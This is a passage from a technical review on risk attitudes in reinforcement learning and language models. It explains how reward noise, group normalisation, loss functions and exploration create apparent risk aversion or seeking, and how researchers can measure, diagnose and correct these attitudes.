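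One result does not fit the simple theory. When rewards were completely random, which makes J zero, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved by 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Some researchers attribute the gain to a limit on the size of each update, which may strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. Others suspect that the model had already seen the benchmark's problems. A third group disputes how much the update limit contributes and whether only Qwen models gain. If the first explanation is right, pure noise can make a model follow its most common strategy, but this would not be a risk attitude either, because that strategy might be safe or risky.

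### A choice between a safe and a risky arm

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a bandit task close to the running example. One arm always pays 0.15, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. The risky arm has the higher mean, 0.25, but the safe arm pays more in three trials out of four. A model that chooses by mean reward should pick the risky arm, and one that chooses by the median or the mode should pick the safe arm.

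Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 16 answers to each of eight prompts per round. Models trained with versions of GRPO and PPO at first learned to choose the risky arm more often, but their performance later collapsed. A model trained with a more stable version of the method chose the better arm in 100% of tests with new arm names. A version that had to choose without first writing out its reasoning chose the better arm in 81% of tests.

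This does not establish that the models were neutral about risk, because the arms' names hinted at which one was better. The arms were called "Teacher" and "Engineer" in training and "Librarian" and "Trader" in the test, and the better, riskier arm had the name that suggested higher risk and reward. When Wang and colleagues reversed this association, the best agent's success rate fell from 100% to 68%. The agents may therefore have learned, in part, which kind of name to choose.

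The group size may also have helped. If the 16 answers in a group are split evenly between the arms, GRPO's expected sum for the risky answers is about +0.4, so the model moves towards the better arm. With groups of eight, also split evenly, the expected sum is −0.5. If only two of 16 answers choose the risky arm, it is −1.6. The same payoffs could therefore produce either preference, depending on the group size and how often the model initially chooses the risky arm.

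The more stable method also filtered the data in a way that favours the risky arm. In each round it kept only the quarter of prompts with the most varied rewards. Suppose each of the eight groups contains eight risky answers, with an average of two wins per group. The two groups kept would nearly always be those with the most wins, and they would average about 3.4 wins. The model would then learn from a sample in which the risky arm looks much better than it is.

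Neither this experiment nor the checker experiments isolate the effect of reward noise on risk attitude. Wang and colleagues did not vary the noise, and the checker experiments did not offer safe and risky options with known payoffs. Asking a trained model lottery questions can reveal its risk attitude, but not which part of training produced it. A suitable experiment would train copies of one model on the same payoffs, with neutral names for the arms, and vary only the amount of reward noise.

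### Frozen errors favour answers with erratic scores

A system that selects answers by their scores tends to favour overrated ones, an effect called maximisation bias. A reward model's errors are fixed, so scoring the same answers repeatedly does not reduce this bias.

The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, which keeps only the answer with the highest score. Suppose a model writes answers in two styles. Answers in a familiar style are all worth 5, and the reward model scores them correctly. Answers in an unfamiliar style are all worth 4, but their scores have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The system returns one of the worse answers whenever at least one of them scores above 5, which happens 77% of the time with four answers in each style and 99.7% of the time with 16 in each.

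Training with the reward model can have a similar effect. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If β is the strength of this penalty and r is an answer's score, the best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

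original probability × e^(r/β)

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a formula of this kind for GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards. The exponential function increases the probability of overrated answers by more than it reduces that of underrated ones. If a style's scores are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, the training treats the whole style as though it were worth

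m + s²/(2β)

This is the exponential utility from the first section with λ = 1/β, so training favors a wider spread between the scores of different answers. Fresh noise, which is redrawn each time an answer is scored, has no such effect because the objective depends only on each answer's average score.

In the example with two styles, suppose the original model uses each half the time. When β is 1, the unfamiliar style counts as 4 + 2 = 6, and its share rises to 73%. The average score rises from 4.5 to about 7.2, while the true average quality falls from 4.5 to 4.3. A stronger penalty limits this loss of quality, and when β is above 2, the familiar style gains share instead.

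An observer who compared only the two styles would see a preference for the more variable one. Whether this preference is a mistake depends on where the variation comes from. If some answers in the unfamiliar style really were much better than others, the model could learn to write more of the good ones, so the bonus for spread would be justified.

### Rewards from a majority vote

Some methods use no answer key or reward model. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and each answer that matches it gets a reward. Training therefore makes the most common answer more common by design. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, the wrong answer will usually become the label, and taking more samples makes this more likely.

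The mode here is the model's most common answer, which need not be an option's most common payoff. The two are the same when a model predicts payoffs and its answers match the odds. Suppose a model predicts the payoff of the risky option in the running example, answering 0 in 90% of cases and 100 in 10%. The vote will nearly always reward 0, and training will remove the answer 100. A planner that relied on the prediction would then take the sure 5.

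Gupta and Joshi report that majority voting can work well on small sets of questions. In one experiment it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics competition from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers used as labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. When the majority was wrong, most of the other wrong answers did not match it, so they correctly got no reward.

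Longer training on larger sets removes this advantage because the wrong answers come to agree. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, although the average reward kept rising. In another, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. Average accuracy can also hide the damage. In a study of three models trained on rewards they generated themselves, 21.6% of problems went from solvable to unsolved and only 0.7% went the other way, while accuracy on the first try stayed level or rose. We would expect this if the models became more certain of their usual answer, since they would then always solve the problems where that answer was right and never solve the others.

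Ordinary GRPO with an accurate checker also favours common answers, but only among correct ones. Rad and colleagues show that if several strategies are correct, the one with the highest initial probability eventually displaces the others. The model samples that strategy more often, so more of the updates reinforce it. All the correct strategies earn the same reward, so settling on one doesn't lower the model's expected reward, but it does remove alternatives that might have worked on other questions.

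## How to measure a risk attitude and find its cause

An agent may keep choosing a certain reward of 5 over a one-in-ten chance of 100 because of early bad luck, because its loss function ignores rare wins, or because training normalises its rewards. The choice looks the same in each case, so to find the cause, a researcher needs a finer measure than a single choice and then has to change one part of the training at a time.

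### Measuring the risk premium

A test with equal means, like the one in Haupt and Narayanan's definition of risk aversion, shows only how an agent breaks ties. Suppose two agents choose between a sure 10 and the risky option of the running example, which is worth 10 on average. Both take the sure 10, so the test would not distinguish them. But when the sure payoff falls to 9, the first agent switches to the risky option, while the second keeps taking the sure payoff until it falls below 4.

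The risk premium measures an agent's risk attitude. It is the risky option's mean payoff minus its certainty equivalent, which is the sure payoff at which the agent chooses each option half the time. In this example, the premium is less than 1 for the first agent and 6 for the second. To find the premium, a researcher keeps the risky option fixed and repeats the experiment with different sure payoffs. Changing the chance of winning instead would also change the spread of the risky option's payoffs.

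Ordinary bandit agents need a new set of training runs for each sure payoff. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by training networks with memory on many two-armed bandits, so that each network could learn a new bandit within 20 rounds. One arm gave a sure payoff and the other gave normally distributed rewards with a variance of 0.5. For every combination of the sure payoff and the risky arm's mean, they plotted how often the network chose the sure arm in the last round. The risk premium is the distance on this plot between the line where the network chose both arms equally often and the diagonal where the arms have equal means.

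Four of the five networks had an explicit risk term, but the one without it was still slightly risk-averse. Delétang and colleagues believe that noisy exploration during training caused this, though they did not vary the exploration to test it. The networks trained to be risk-averse chose almost at random over a wide range of payoffs, so a single premium describes their behaviour poorly.

The point of even choice can also mislead when payoffs are lumpy. Suppose many agents try the risky option a few times each and then take whichever option has the higher average. Half of them take the risky option when the sure payoff equals their median estimate. After six tries, 53% of agents have seen no win, so the median estimate is 0 and the premium is 10. After seven tries, 52% have seen at least one win, so the median estimate is 14.3 and the premium is −4.3. One more try makes the agents look risk-seeking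 instead of strongly risk-averse, although the average estimate is 10 both times. Reporting the share of risky choices at every sure payoff is therefore safer than reporting only the point of even choice.

How the premium changes during training gives a first clue to its cause. If it shrinks as the agent gathers data, the agent probably had too few samples. If it settles above zero, the cause may be a loss function with the wrong fixed point. With a Huber threshold of 1, for example, the premium for the risky option approaches 9.89. But a constant learning rate can also produce a lasting premium through the hot stove effect, so a lasting premium alone doesn't show which of the two is responsible.

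### One mixed policy or many committed ones

Researchers usually repeat a training run with different random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random number generator. Suppose that the agents from 100 runs choose the risky option half the time on average. Each agent may be choosing at random, or half the agents may always take the risky option while the other half never do. Only the first case is indifference, but a plot of the average looks the same in both.

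Giving each agent several test choices can show whether the agents choose at random, with equal probability, or have each committed to one option, as long as the researcher stops them from learning during the test. With 20 choices per agent, about 96% of random choosers would take the risky option between 6 and 14 times, whereas committed agents would take it 0 or 20 times.

The distinction also determines how much data a study needs. If the agents have committed, a thousand choices from one agent carry no more information about the training method than one choice. With 100 committed agents split evenly, the standard error of the risky share is 5 percentage points, however often each agent chooses. Delétang and colleagues used 30 seeds for every point on their plots, but they trained only one network for each strength of the risk term. The variation across seeds therefore seems to reflect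 luck within an episode, not differences between training runs.

### A menu that separates four criteria

In the running example, an agent that follows the median, one that follows the mode and one that minimises variance all take the sure 5. A menu of four options can separate them:

- A pays 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0.
- B pays 0, 3 or 4 with probabilities 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25.
- C pays 5 with probability 0.4, and 0, 1 or 2 with probability 0.2 each.
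- D always pays 1.5.

| Option | Mean | Median | Mode | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **4** | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| B | 1.9 | **3** | 0 | 1.8 |
| C | 2.6 | 2 | **5** | 2.1 |
| D | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **0** |

Each option is best by exactly one criterion. An agent that maximises expected reward takes A, one that maximises the median takes B, one that maximises the mode takes C, and one that only minimises variance takes D.

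A choice of C is still ambiguous, because the agent may be weighing the mean against the variance rather than following the mode. An agent that maximizes the mean minus c times the variance also chooses C when c is between about 0.07 and 0.26. A second menu can distinguish the two. If C's three small payoffs become −2, −1 and 0, its mode is still 5 but its mean falls to 1.4. D then has a higher mean and less variance than C, so an agent that penalizes variance no longer chooses C, while one that follows the mode still does.

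The agents also need enough experience with the menu. If agents try each option once and then take the one that gave the highest reward, 40% pick A, 29% pick C, 20% pick B and 11% pick D. All of these agents compare average rewards, but someone who watched only one of them could attribute any of the four criteria to it. After 100 tries of each option, more than 99% pick A. The researcher should also shuffle the names and positions of the options, since agents can learn to choose by these instead of by the rewards.

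### Caution that maximises expected reward

Some agents avoid danger simply because danger lowers their average reward. The best-known example is cliff walking, from Sutton and Barto's textbook. An agent starts at one end of the bottom row of a 4-by-12 grid and must reach the other end. The squares between are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest path takes 13 steps and runs along the cliff's edge.

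Q-learning learns the edge path because its updates assume the agent will take the best action from the next square onwards. SARSA, a closely related algorithm, updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, which is sometimes random. It learns a longer path away from the edge.

With an exploration rate of 0.1, an agent has a 2.5% chance of randomly stepping over the edge from each of the ten squares beside the cliff. Ignoring sideways detours, it falls on about 22% of its attempts, or 0.29 times for each successful crossing. Falls reduce the reward by an average of about 29 per successful crossing, while the path along the top row takes four extra steps. As long as the agent keeps exploring, SARSA's detour has the higher expected reward. The two algorithms estimate the values of different policies, one with random actions and one without.

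If a researcher turns exploration off after training, the SARSA agent still takes its detour. It then looks risk-averse, because the extra steps no longer gain anything. To find out whether it is, the researcher has to compare the expected total rewards of the two paths under the training conditions. Another check is to retrain the agent with an exploration rate below about 1%. The edge path is then the best one, so SARSA should switch to it.

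Delétang and colleagues saw the same kind of caution in a grid where the agent lost 1 point for each step in water and a strong wind moved it in a random direction half the time. The agent without a risk term took a path that was longer than the shortest one but further from the water, and it had the highest average return of the five agents they compared. The most risk-averse agent took an even longer path and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A detour around the water was therefore evidence of risk aversion only when it was longer than needed to maximize average return.

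Failures that end an episode cause the same confusion, because the agent loses all its later reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, so its expected total is 100. It can instead take an action that gives a reward of 1.9 at once but has a 1% chance of ending the episode. That chance lowers its expected future reward by 0.99, which is more than the extra 0.9 it would gain, so the agent should refuse. The risk premium has to be calculated from total returns, because an observer who counted only immediate rewards would see a premium of at least 0.9 here.

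### Changing one part of the training

After ruling out justified caution, a researcher can narrow down the cause by intervening. Each intervention in the table changes one part of the training or the test, and the researcher then measures the premium again over many seeds.

| Intervention | The attitude should weaken if it comes from | The attitude should remain if it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent learn from forgone payoffs | Hot stove effect, early commitment | Loss function, reward clipping |
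| Replace every reward by its option's mean | Noise in the rewards, whatever the mechanism | Reward clipping, names or positions of options, justified caution |
| Train for longer with steady exploration, or lower the learning rate | Hot stove effect, small samples, early commitment | Loss function, reward clipping, group normalisation |
| Use squared error on unclipped rewards | Loss function, reward clipping | Hot stove effect, maximisation bias |
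| Stop dividing by the group's standard deviation | Group normalisation | Early commitment, frozen errors in a reward model |
| Add fresh zero-mean noise to the safe option's reward only | Hot stove effect, maximisation bias, group normalisation | A loss function that follows the median, a response to the outcomes themselves |
| Turn exploration off at test time | Random picks during the test | Anything already stored in the estimates or the policy |

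Replacing rewards with their means is a good first step, because it leaves the best policy unchanged for an agent that maximises expected reward. In the running example, the agent then chooses between a sure 5 and a sure 10. An agent with a Huber loss takes the 10, while an agent with rewards clipped at 1 receives 1 from both options and has no reason to prefer either. The intervention can therefore also distinguish the effect of a Huber loss from that of clipping.

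The noise test makes the safe option's reward variable but leaves its outcome unchanged. For a softmax agent with a constant learning rate α and normally distributed rewards, the method from the section on the hot stove effect gives a premium of

αβ(σ²_risky − σ²_safe) / (2(2 − α))

where β is the strength with which the agent follows its estimates. If the noise gives the safe option's reward the same variance as the risky option's, the premium disappears. If the researcher adds equal noise to both options, the premium does not change at all. A test that adds noise everywhere could therefore miss the hot stove effect completely.

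Some interventions have side effects. In the running example, a group of eight answers with one win has a standard deviation of about 32, so removing the division by the standard deviation makes the group's updates about 32 times larger. Large updates can themselves cause early commitment, so the researcher has to lower the learning rate to compensate. Longer training is uninformative if exploration fades quickly or if a constant learning rate keeps the estimates fluctuating.

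Causes can also cancel. For example, a higher learning rate for good surprises can offset the hot stove effect, and the premium may then be close to zero until an intervention removes one of the two. A premium of zero in ordinary training therefore does not show that every part of the algorithm is risk-neutral, and removing a real cause can make the attitude stronger.

### What a fitted risk parameter leaves open

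Another approach, inverse risk-sensitive learning, uses only the agent's behaviour. It assumes that the agent maximises an objective with a risk parameter and estimates the parameter value that best explains the agent's choices. The fitted model can predict further choices well, but several causes can produce the same value.

With normally distributed payoffs, for example, the softmax agent's long-run choices match those of an agent that knows the payoffs and has a variance penalty in its objective. At a learning rate of 0.5 and a β of 3, fitting either agent's choices would give a variance penalty of 0.5. Lowering the learning rate would change only the softmax agent's choices.

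It is also hard to identify the form of the objective from few gambles. Suppose an agent is indifferent between the risky option and a sure 3.6. Three rules fit this observation:

| Rule | Value of 100 with probability 0.1 | Value of 100 with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative errors weighted three times | 3.6 | 25 |
| Exponential utility with λ = −0.0275 | 3.6 | 23 |
| Mean minus 0.0071 times the variance | 3.6 | 32 |

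A second gamble can distinguish between the rules, but it doesn't explain where the agent's rule came from. For instance, Shen and colleagues' general method covers both deliberate risk sensitivity and a Huber loss chosen for stability.

Whether a test can separate two explanations also depends on the distribution of payoffs. Delétang and colleagues designed an update rule that gives more weight to negative errors, with the weight changing gradually as the error changes. They proved that for normally distributed payoffs, the rule's fixed point exactly equals the exponential-utility value, so no test with such payoffs could separate the two. The values differ when payoffs are spread evenly between −2 and 2. At the most cautious setting in the experiments, the calculated values are about −1.62 for the update rule and −1.31 for exponential utility.

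Sometimes the model a researcher fits determines whether there appears to be a risk attitude at all. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) fitted two versions of prospect theory, a psychological model of choice under risk, to the same human choices. In both versions, an exponent of 1 means neutrality and one near 0 means strong risk aversion. The estimated exponent was 0.04 in the first version and 0.87 in the second, although the two fitted about equally well. Ge and colleagues attribute the difference to the first version, in which the effects of loss aversion and random choice are hard to separate.

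Randomness in choices causes a more general problem, which Apesteguia and Ballester described in 2018. In some standard models, the difference in utility between two gambles shrinks as risk aversion grows. With a fixed amount of randomness, an extremely risk-averse agent then chooses almost at random, so the same share of safe choices can fit both moderate and very high risk aversion. A learning agent's exploration adds such randomness. Fitting the model to the whole learning process instead of the final choices helps, because the agent's reaction to each reward gives evidence of how it updates, but only an intervention can confirm the cause of the risk attitude.

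### Putting lotteries to language models

A researcher can describe two gambles to a language model and ask it to choose one. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. Each portfolio had an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation between 10% and 55%. For models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster read the scores the model assigned to each letter. For the others, they estimated choice probabilities, mostly from repeated answers.

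All twelve models were risk-averse, but their estimated risk parameters differed by a factor of nearly four. By the fitted formula, a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% would be as attractive to Qwen3-8B, the least risk-averse model, as one with an expected return of about 7.6% and a standard deviation of 30%. For Ministral-3-8B, the most risk-averse, the second portfolio would need an expected return of about 17.2%.

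The models also responded to irrelevant features. When both portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means treating the two positions equally. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Position bias matters because a risk premium is measured at the point of indifference, where the bias can distort the result most. Buchanan and Foster corrected for position by presenting each pair in both orders. They nevertheless regard the bias as harmless because it appeared between identical portfolios, where the choice has no consequences.

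To check the method, they trained a small Llama model towards two known risk parameters, 0.0001 and 0.0045, and then estimated them from new menus. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456, so the method can recover a parameter quite closely if the model follows the assumed formula. The paper says both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by its own standard errors both lie outside.

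Ge and colleagues compared 20 language models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles. They either stated the probabilities or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs, and asked each model ten times in every condition. Among the leading commercial and open models, the choices of models trained for step-by-step reasoning correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models, whose choices changed more with the order and wording of the options, and much more when past payoffs replaced stated probabilities.

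The models differed mainly in how consistently they chose, so these correlations do not mean that conversational models have a stronger risk attitude. When the gambles came with stated probabilities, the fitted exponents for the seven commercial and leading open models ranged only from 0.79 to 0.93, with no clear gap between the two groups. The problem of mixed and committed agents arises again in the human data. Ge and colleagues treated all participants as one population and found that people were much less decisive than the models. But an even split among people may mean either that each person was undecided or that people had firm but different preferences.

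Other studies used different questions. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) asks the model, in separate prompts, for the highest price it would pay for a gamble, which gives a certainty equivalent directly, and for a choice between two gambles. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, gave two OpenAI models the demographic details of survey participants in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing and asked them to predict the participants' lottery choices. Both models predicted more cautious choices than the participants made, though o1-mini was closer than ChatGPT-4o. These predictions may not match what the models would choose for themselves.

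Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, used three tasks instead of lotteries: steering a simulated drone, sorting patients by urgency and allocating investments. Six models and 100 people first rated the danger in each task and then chose how boldly to act, so the study could separate how risky a situation seemed to them from how they responded to it. Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks.

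The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Across all six models, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others was only 0.33 and not statistically significant. The perfect agreement that Sun and colleagues report depends on excluding Grok 4. The tasks also have no agreed expected payoff, so a cautious choice may reflect a different view of how bad a crash or a missed diagnosis would be.

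### Why stated choices may differ from learned attitudes

A lottery question measures how a model responds to a description, whereas the attitudes in earlier sections arise when an agent repeatedly receives rewards and updates its policy. A model that learned to avoid a risky way of solving programming tasks because its early attempts failed may still correctly calculate the expected value of a described lottery. The dollars in the question have no connection to the rewards the model received in training, and its answer may come from economics textbooks or personal finance conversations in its training data.

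A question that lists past payoffs is closer to learning from experience, but the model only reads the payoffs and does not update its weights. Ge and colleagues found large changes between the two formats, which is a reason not to generalise from one to the other. They also compared open models at successive stages of training and found that reinforcement learning had no systematic effect on the lottery choices. They suspect that the earlier stage of training on example answers caused the difference between reasoning and conversational models. If so, a lottery test is not very informative about the effects of noisy rewards.

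The measured risk attitude can also depend on the form of the answer. Buchanan and Foster measured what a model picks before it reasons, and note that its preference might change if it could deliberate. Ge and colleagues found that asking for a one-sentence explanation made most models' choices more like those of an expected-payoff maximiser, while asking for a mathematical explanation often made them less like those.

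Even a risk attitude that researchers train on purpose may depend on how the choice is presented. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested models trained to follow exponential utility with λ = −0.01 per dollar. An agent with this objective values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38. When the researchers let models that had learned from menus of options allocate a budget freely instead, the models often put all of it on the gamble.

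The stakes of a question also limit what it can measure. In one item that Dhoot and colleagues used, the first option wins $28,000 with probability 0.86 and the second wins $890,000 with probability 0.78. Both otherwise lose $70,000. At λ = −0.01 the loss outweighs everything else, so the target agent takes the option with the smaller chance of losing. The item therefore cannot distinguish the target agent from a model that only follows this rule. Gambles near the point of indifference are more informative, and Dhoot and colleagues included some. One of their trained models, based on Gemma-4-31B, was too cautious on every one of them.

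## How to remove or set a risk attitude

Researchers usually remove a risk attitude by changing the part of training that causes it. Double estimators counter maximisation bias, mean-preserving value targets replace compressed ones, and dropping the division by the standard deviation removes the effect of group normalisation. The hot stove effect is harder to remove because an agent that averages its rewards correctly can still gather too few of them after bad luck.

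### Making unlucky payoffs count for more

Haupt and Narayanan propose two corrections for ε-greedy agents. The first, reweighted ε-greedy, divides each payoff by the square root of the agent's probability of choosing that action at the time. Without this correction, if the safe action always pays 0, the agent's preference depends on the running total of its risky payoffs, which changes often when it is above zero and seldom when it is below.

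At ε = 0.1, the agent takes the risky action with probability 0.95 when the total is above zero, and each payoff is multiplied by 1/√0.95, or about 1.03. When the total is below zero, the probability is 0.05 and the multiplier is 1/√0.05, or about 4.5, so the total moves rarely but in large steps. The variance added per round is the probability of a step times the variance of the weighted payoff, which is 0.95 × σ²/0.95 = σ² above zero and 0.05 × σ²/0.05 = σ² below. Because these are equal, the total spends half its time on each side in the long run.

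The theorem covers two actions with a mean payoff of zero, one of them constant, and requires enough exploration. The paper prints the exploration rate as t^(1/2+κ), with κ between 0 and 1/2, but this can't be a probability because it is larger than one. The exponent should be −1/2+κ, which fits the rate of t^(−0.49) used in the simulations of this theorem. At that rate, the agent makes about 65 random picks in the first 1,000 rounds, compared with about 7 at a rate of 1/t. In the simulations, agents were risk-neutral at the higher rate and favoured the safe action at 1/t. At 1/t, the weight on a neglected action's payoff grows as fast as the typical size of the total, so a single payoff can determine the agent's preference for a long time.

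The restriction to a mean of zero matters more than the simulations suggest. Haupt and Narayanan found that agents were also neutral between two variable actions that both averaged 0.5, but positive rewards help the method, because the large weights inflate the estimate of a neglected action and bring the agent back to it. When rewards are negative, the weights lower that estimate instead. Suppose the agent usually takes an action that always gives −5 and neglects one that averages −2. At ε = 0.1, it values the first at about −5.1 and the second at about −8.9, so it stays with the worse action. Subtracting the safe action's known reward from every reward before the weighting avoids this.

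The method also fails with more actions. When Haupt and Narayanan added a third action that always paid −1, the agents favoured the safe action. That bias may fade in longer runs, since an action that never looks best does not change how fast the risky total moves on either side of zero. Adding more noisy actions with the same mean creates a lasting bias against the safe action, which is then the greedy choice only if every noisy action's total is below zero. This happens 25% of the time with two noisy actions and 0.1% of the time with ten, whereas a neutral agent would choose the safe action 33% and 9% of the time.

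### Why the unbiased weight overshoots

In Haupt and Narayanan's simulation, agents that divided each payoff by the choice probability, rather than by its square root, chose the risky action most of the time. Dividing by the probability is a standard way to get an unbiased estimate from unevenly sampled data, so it might seem a natural way to correct an agent whose estimates are too low.

The formula for oscillating Brownian motion explains the result. With the full weight, the variance per round is σ²/0.95 above zero and σ²/0.05 below, so the total now moves faster below zero and spends most of its time above zero. The table shows the long-run preference at ε = 0.1 for several weights, where π is the agent's probability of choosing the action.

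| Weight on each payoff | Its size when the risky action is greedy | Its size when the safe action is greedy | Risky action is the greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary ε-greedy) | 1 | 1 | 19% |
| 1/π^(1/4) | 1.01 | 2.1 | 32% |
| 1/π^(1/2) | 1.03 | 4.5 | 50% |
| 1/π^(3/4) | 1.04 | 9.5 | 68% |
| 1/π | 1.05 | 20 | 81% |

The full weight exactly reverses the original risk attitude. Its estimates are right on average, but a neglected action's estimate changes in such large jumps that it soon rises above zero again. Unbiased estimates therefore do not guarantee risk-neutral choices. The Bayesian learners in Denrell's study were likewise right on average but mostly pessimistic. In principle, a developer could use the exponent to set a risk attitude between actions with equal mean rewards, but this would not set a fixed trade-off between risk and mean reward when the means differ.

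### A bonus for options the agent has seldom tried

Haupt and Narayanan's second correction adds an optimism bonus to each action's average payoff:

ρ × √(log t / N)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the agent has tried the action, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. After 1,000 rounds, an action with 10 tries gets a bonus of 0.83ρ and one with 990 tries gets 0.08ρ. The bonus of a neglected action keeps growing until the agent tries it again, so unlucky rewards cannot make the agent avoid it permanently. The upper confidence bound algorithm, a standard method for bandits, uses the same idea.

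This correction works for any number of actions with the same mean, provided that ρ is large enough and the random exploration fades to zero. In simulations with payoffs between −1 and 1, agents were neutral at ρ = 2 but favoured the safe action at ρ = 0.02. (The captions of the two plots for ρ = 2 describe the safe action as the more common choice, which contradicts their own labels and the text.)

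The theorem does not give the required size of ρ, which depends on the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 100 has the same effect as dividing ρ by 100, so with payoffs between −100 and 100, the value of 2 that worked would behave like the 0.02 that failed.

A large bonus also reduces reward. In the running example, an agent with ρ = 200 would choose the safe option in roughly a quarter of its first 10,000 rounds and lose about 13,000 in expected reward. An ordinary ε-greedy agent with ε fixed at 0.1 would lose only about 4,000 over the same period, despite its apparent caution. A smaller bonus would lose less reward, but somebody has to tune it. If the aim is to earn more reward, neutrality between equally good options is therefore not worth any loss of reward.

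### Adding noise to the quiet options

Vivanti and colleagues add noise to the safe option's rewards instead of changing the estimates. This can help because a softmax agent's risk premium disappears when both options' rewards are equally noisy.

Their method, adaptive symmetric reward noising, starts with a trial period in which the agent records each reward and how much it changed the estimate. The program sorts the rewards into bins by the size of this change and calculates the standard deviation in each bin. From then on, it adds zero-mean, normally distributed noise to every reward, with standard deviation

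√(S_max² − S_b²)

where S_b is the standard deviation of the reward's own bin and S_max is the largest of any bin. If one bin has a standard deviation of 0 and the noisiest has 2.5, rewards in the first get noise of 2.5 and rewards in the second get none. The mean reward of every action stays the same.

The broken-armed bandit had trapped all 100 ordinary Q-learning agents. With the added noise, most agents chose the better arm, and their share was still rising slowly. The method also lengthened the drives of the simulated car, whose deep Q-network first learned to drive in an open landscape and then trained for 2,500 games (about nine hours) in a simulated suburb. The car comparison appears to rest on one training run per method and on the longest of the last 20 drives, so luck could account for some of the difference.

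In a follow-up, *Algorithmes de sortie du Piège de la Zone Ennuyeuse* ("Algorithms for escaping the boring area trap"), Noulawe Tchamanbe and Melatagia Yonta (2021) found that the benefit does not last. They ran the method for much longer and with up to five arms. One arm had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 7, and the others had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. They also tested three variants that repeat the trial period at regular intervals. The table shows how often the agents chose the best arm.

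| Method | 2 arms, 500,000 episodes | 2 arms, 600,000 episodes | 5 arms, 500,000 episodes | 5 arms, 600,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original noising | 52% | 40% | 14% | 15% |
| Restarts at the current exploration rate | 82% | 86% | 64% | 57% |
| Restarts with full exploration | 89% | 89% | 79% | 72% |
| Restarts with full exploration and half the learning rate | 96% | 97% | 91% | 82% |

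With five arms, the original method did worse than choosing at random, which would find the best arm 20% of the time. The restarts helped a lot, but each variant also changed the exploration or the learning rate. In the best variant, five restarts cut the learning rate from 0.1 to about 0.003, which by itself would make the estimates much steadier. Noulawe Tchamanbe and Melatagia Yonta did not test a lower learning rate without the noise, so it is unclear how much the noise contributed.

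The added noise must also slow learning, although neither paper measures by how much. In the running example, suppose the agent tries both options equally often until the gap of 5 between their means is twice its standard error. With a constant safe reward, this takes 144 tries of each option. If the safe reward is as noisy as the risky one, it takes 288. The method makes the agent treat both options alike by making the safe option as hard to measure as the risky one. For most agents, a lower learning rate or steady exploration seems a better first choice.

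### Repairing the reward signal

If the variation comes from faulty measurement, the simplest way to reduce it is to measure each outcome several times and average the readings. Averaging nine independent readings cuts the variance of the measurement noise to a ninth. For a softmax agent with a learning rate of 0.1 and β = 0.5, normally distributed measurement noise with a standard deviation of 30 creates a risk premium of about 11.8, and averaging nine readings per reward reduces it to 1.3. This requires nine times as many measurements, which may be too many if people supply the rewards.

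To average out noise in the rewards over time, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network to predict the reward in each situation. The agent updates its values with this prediction instead of the reward it has just received. In the simplest case, the prediction is the average of N past rewards, so its variance is 1/N that of a single reward.

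They tested this on four simulated robots, with ten training runs per case, and compared it with the better of two versions of the PPO algorithm. With normally distributed reward noise, the average gain rose from 29% at a standard deviation of 0.1 to 176% at 0.4. Without noise, the method lowered performance by about 8% because the agent had to learn a prediction it did not need. When random values replaced 40% of the rewards, the average gain was 557%, but most of this came from one robot with a gain of over 2,000%. The gains on the other three were between 35% and 110%.

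In later tests on the same four robots, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) found that reward estimation performed only about as well as plain PPO on average (*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*). They suggest that the drawbacks of learning the rewards sometimes outweigh the benefit of steadier rewards.

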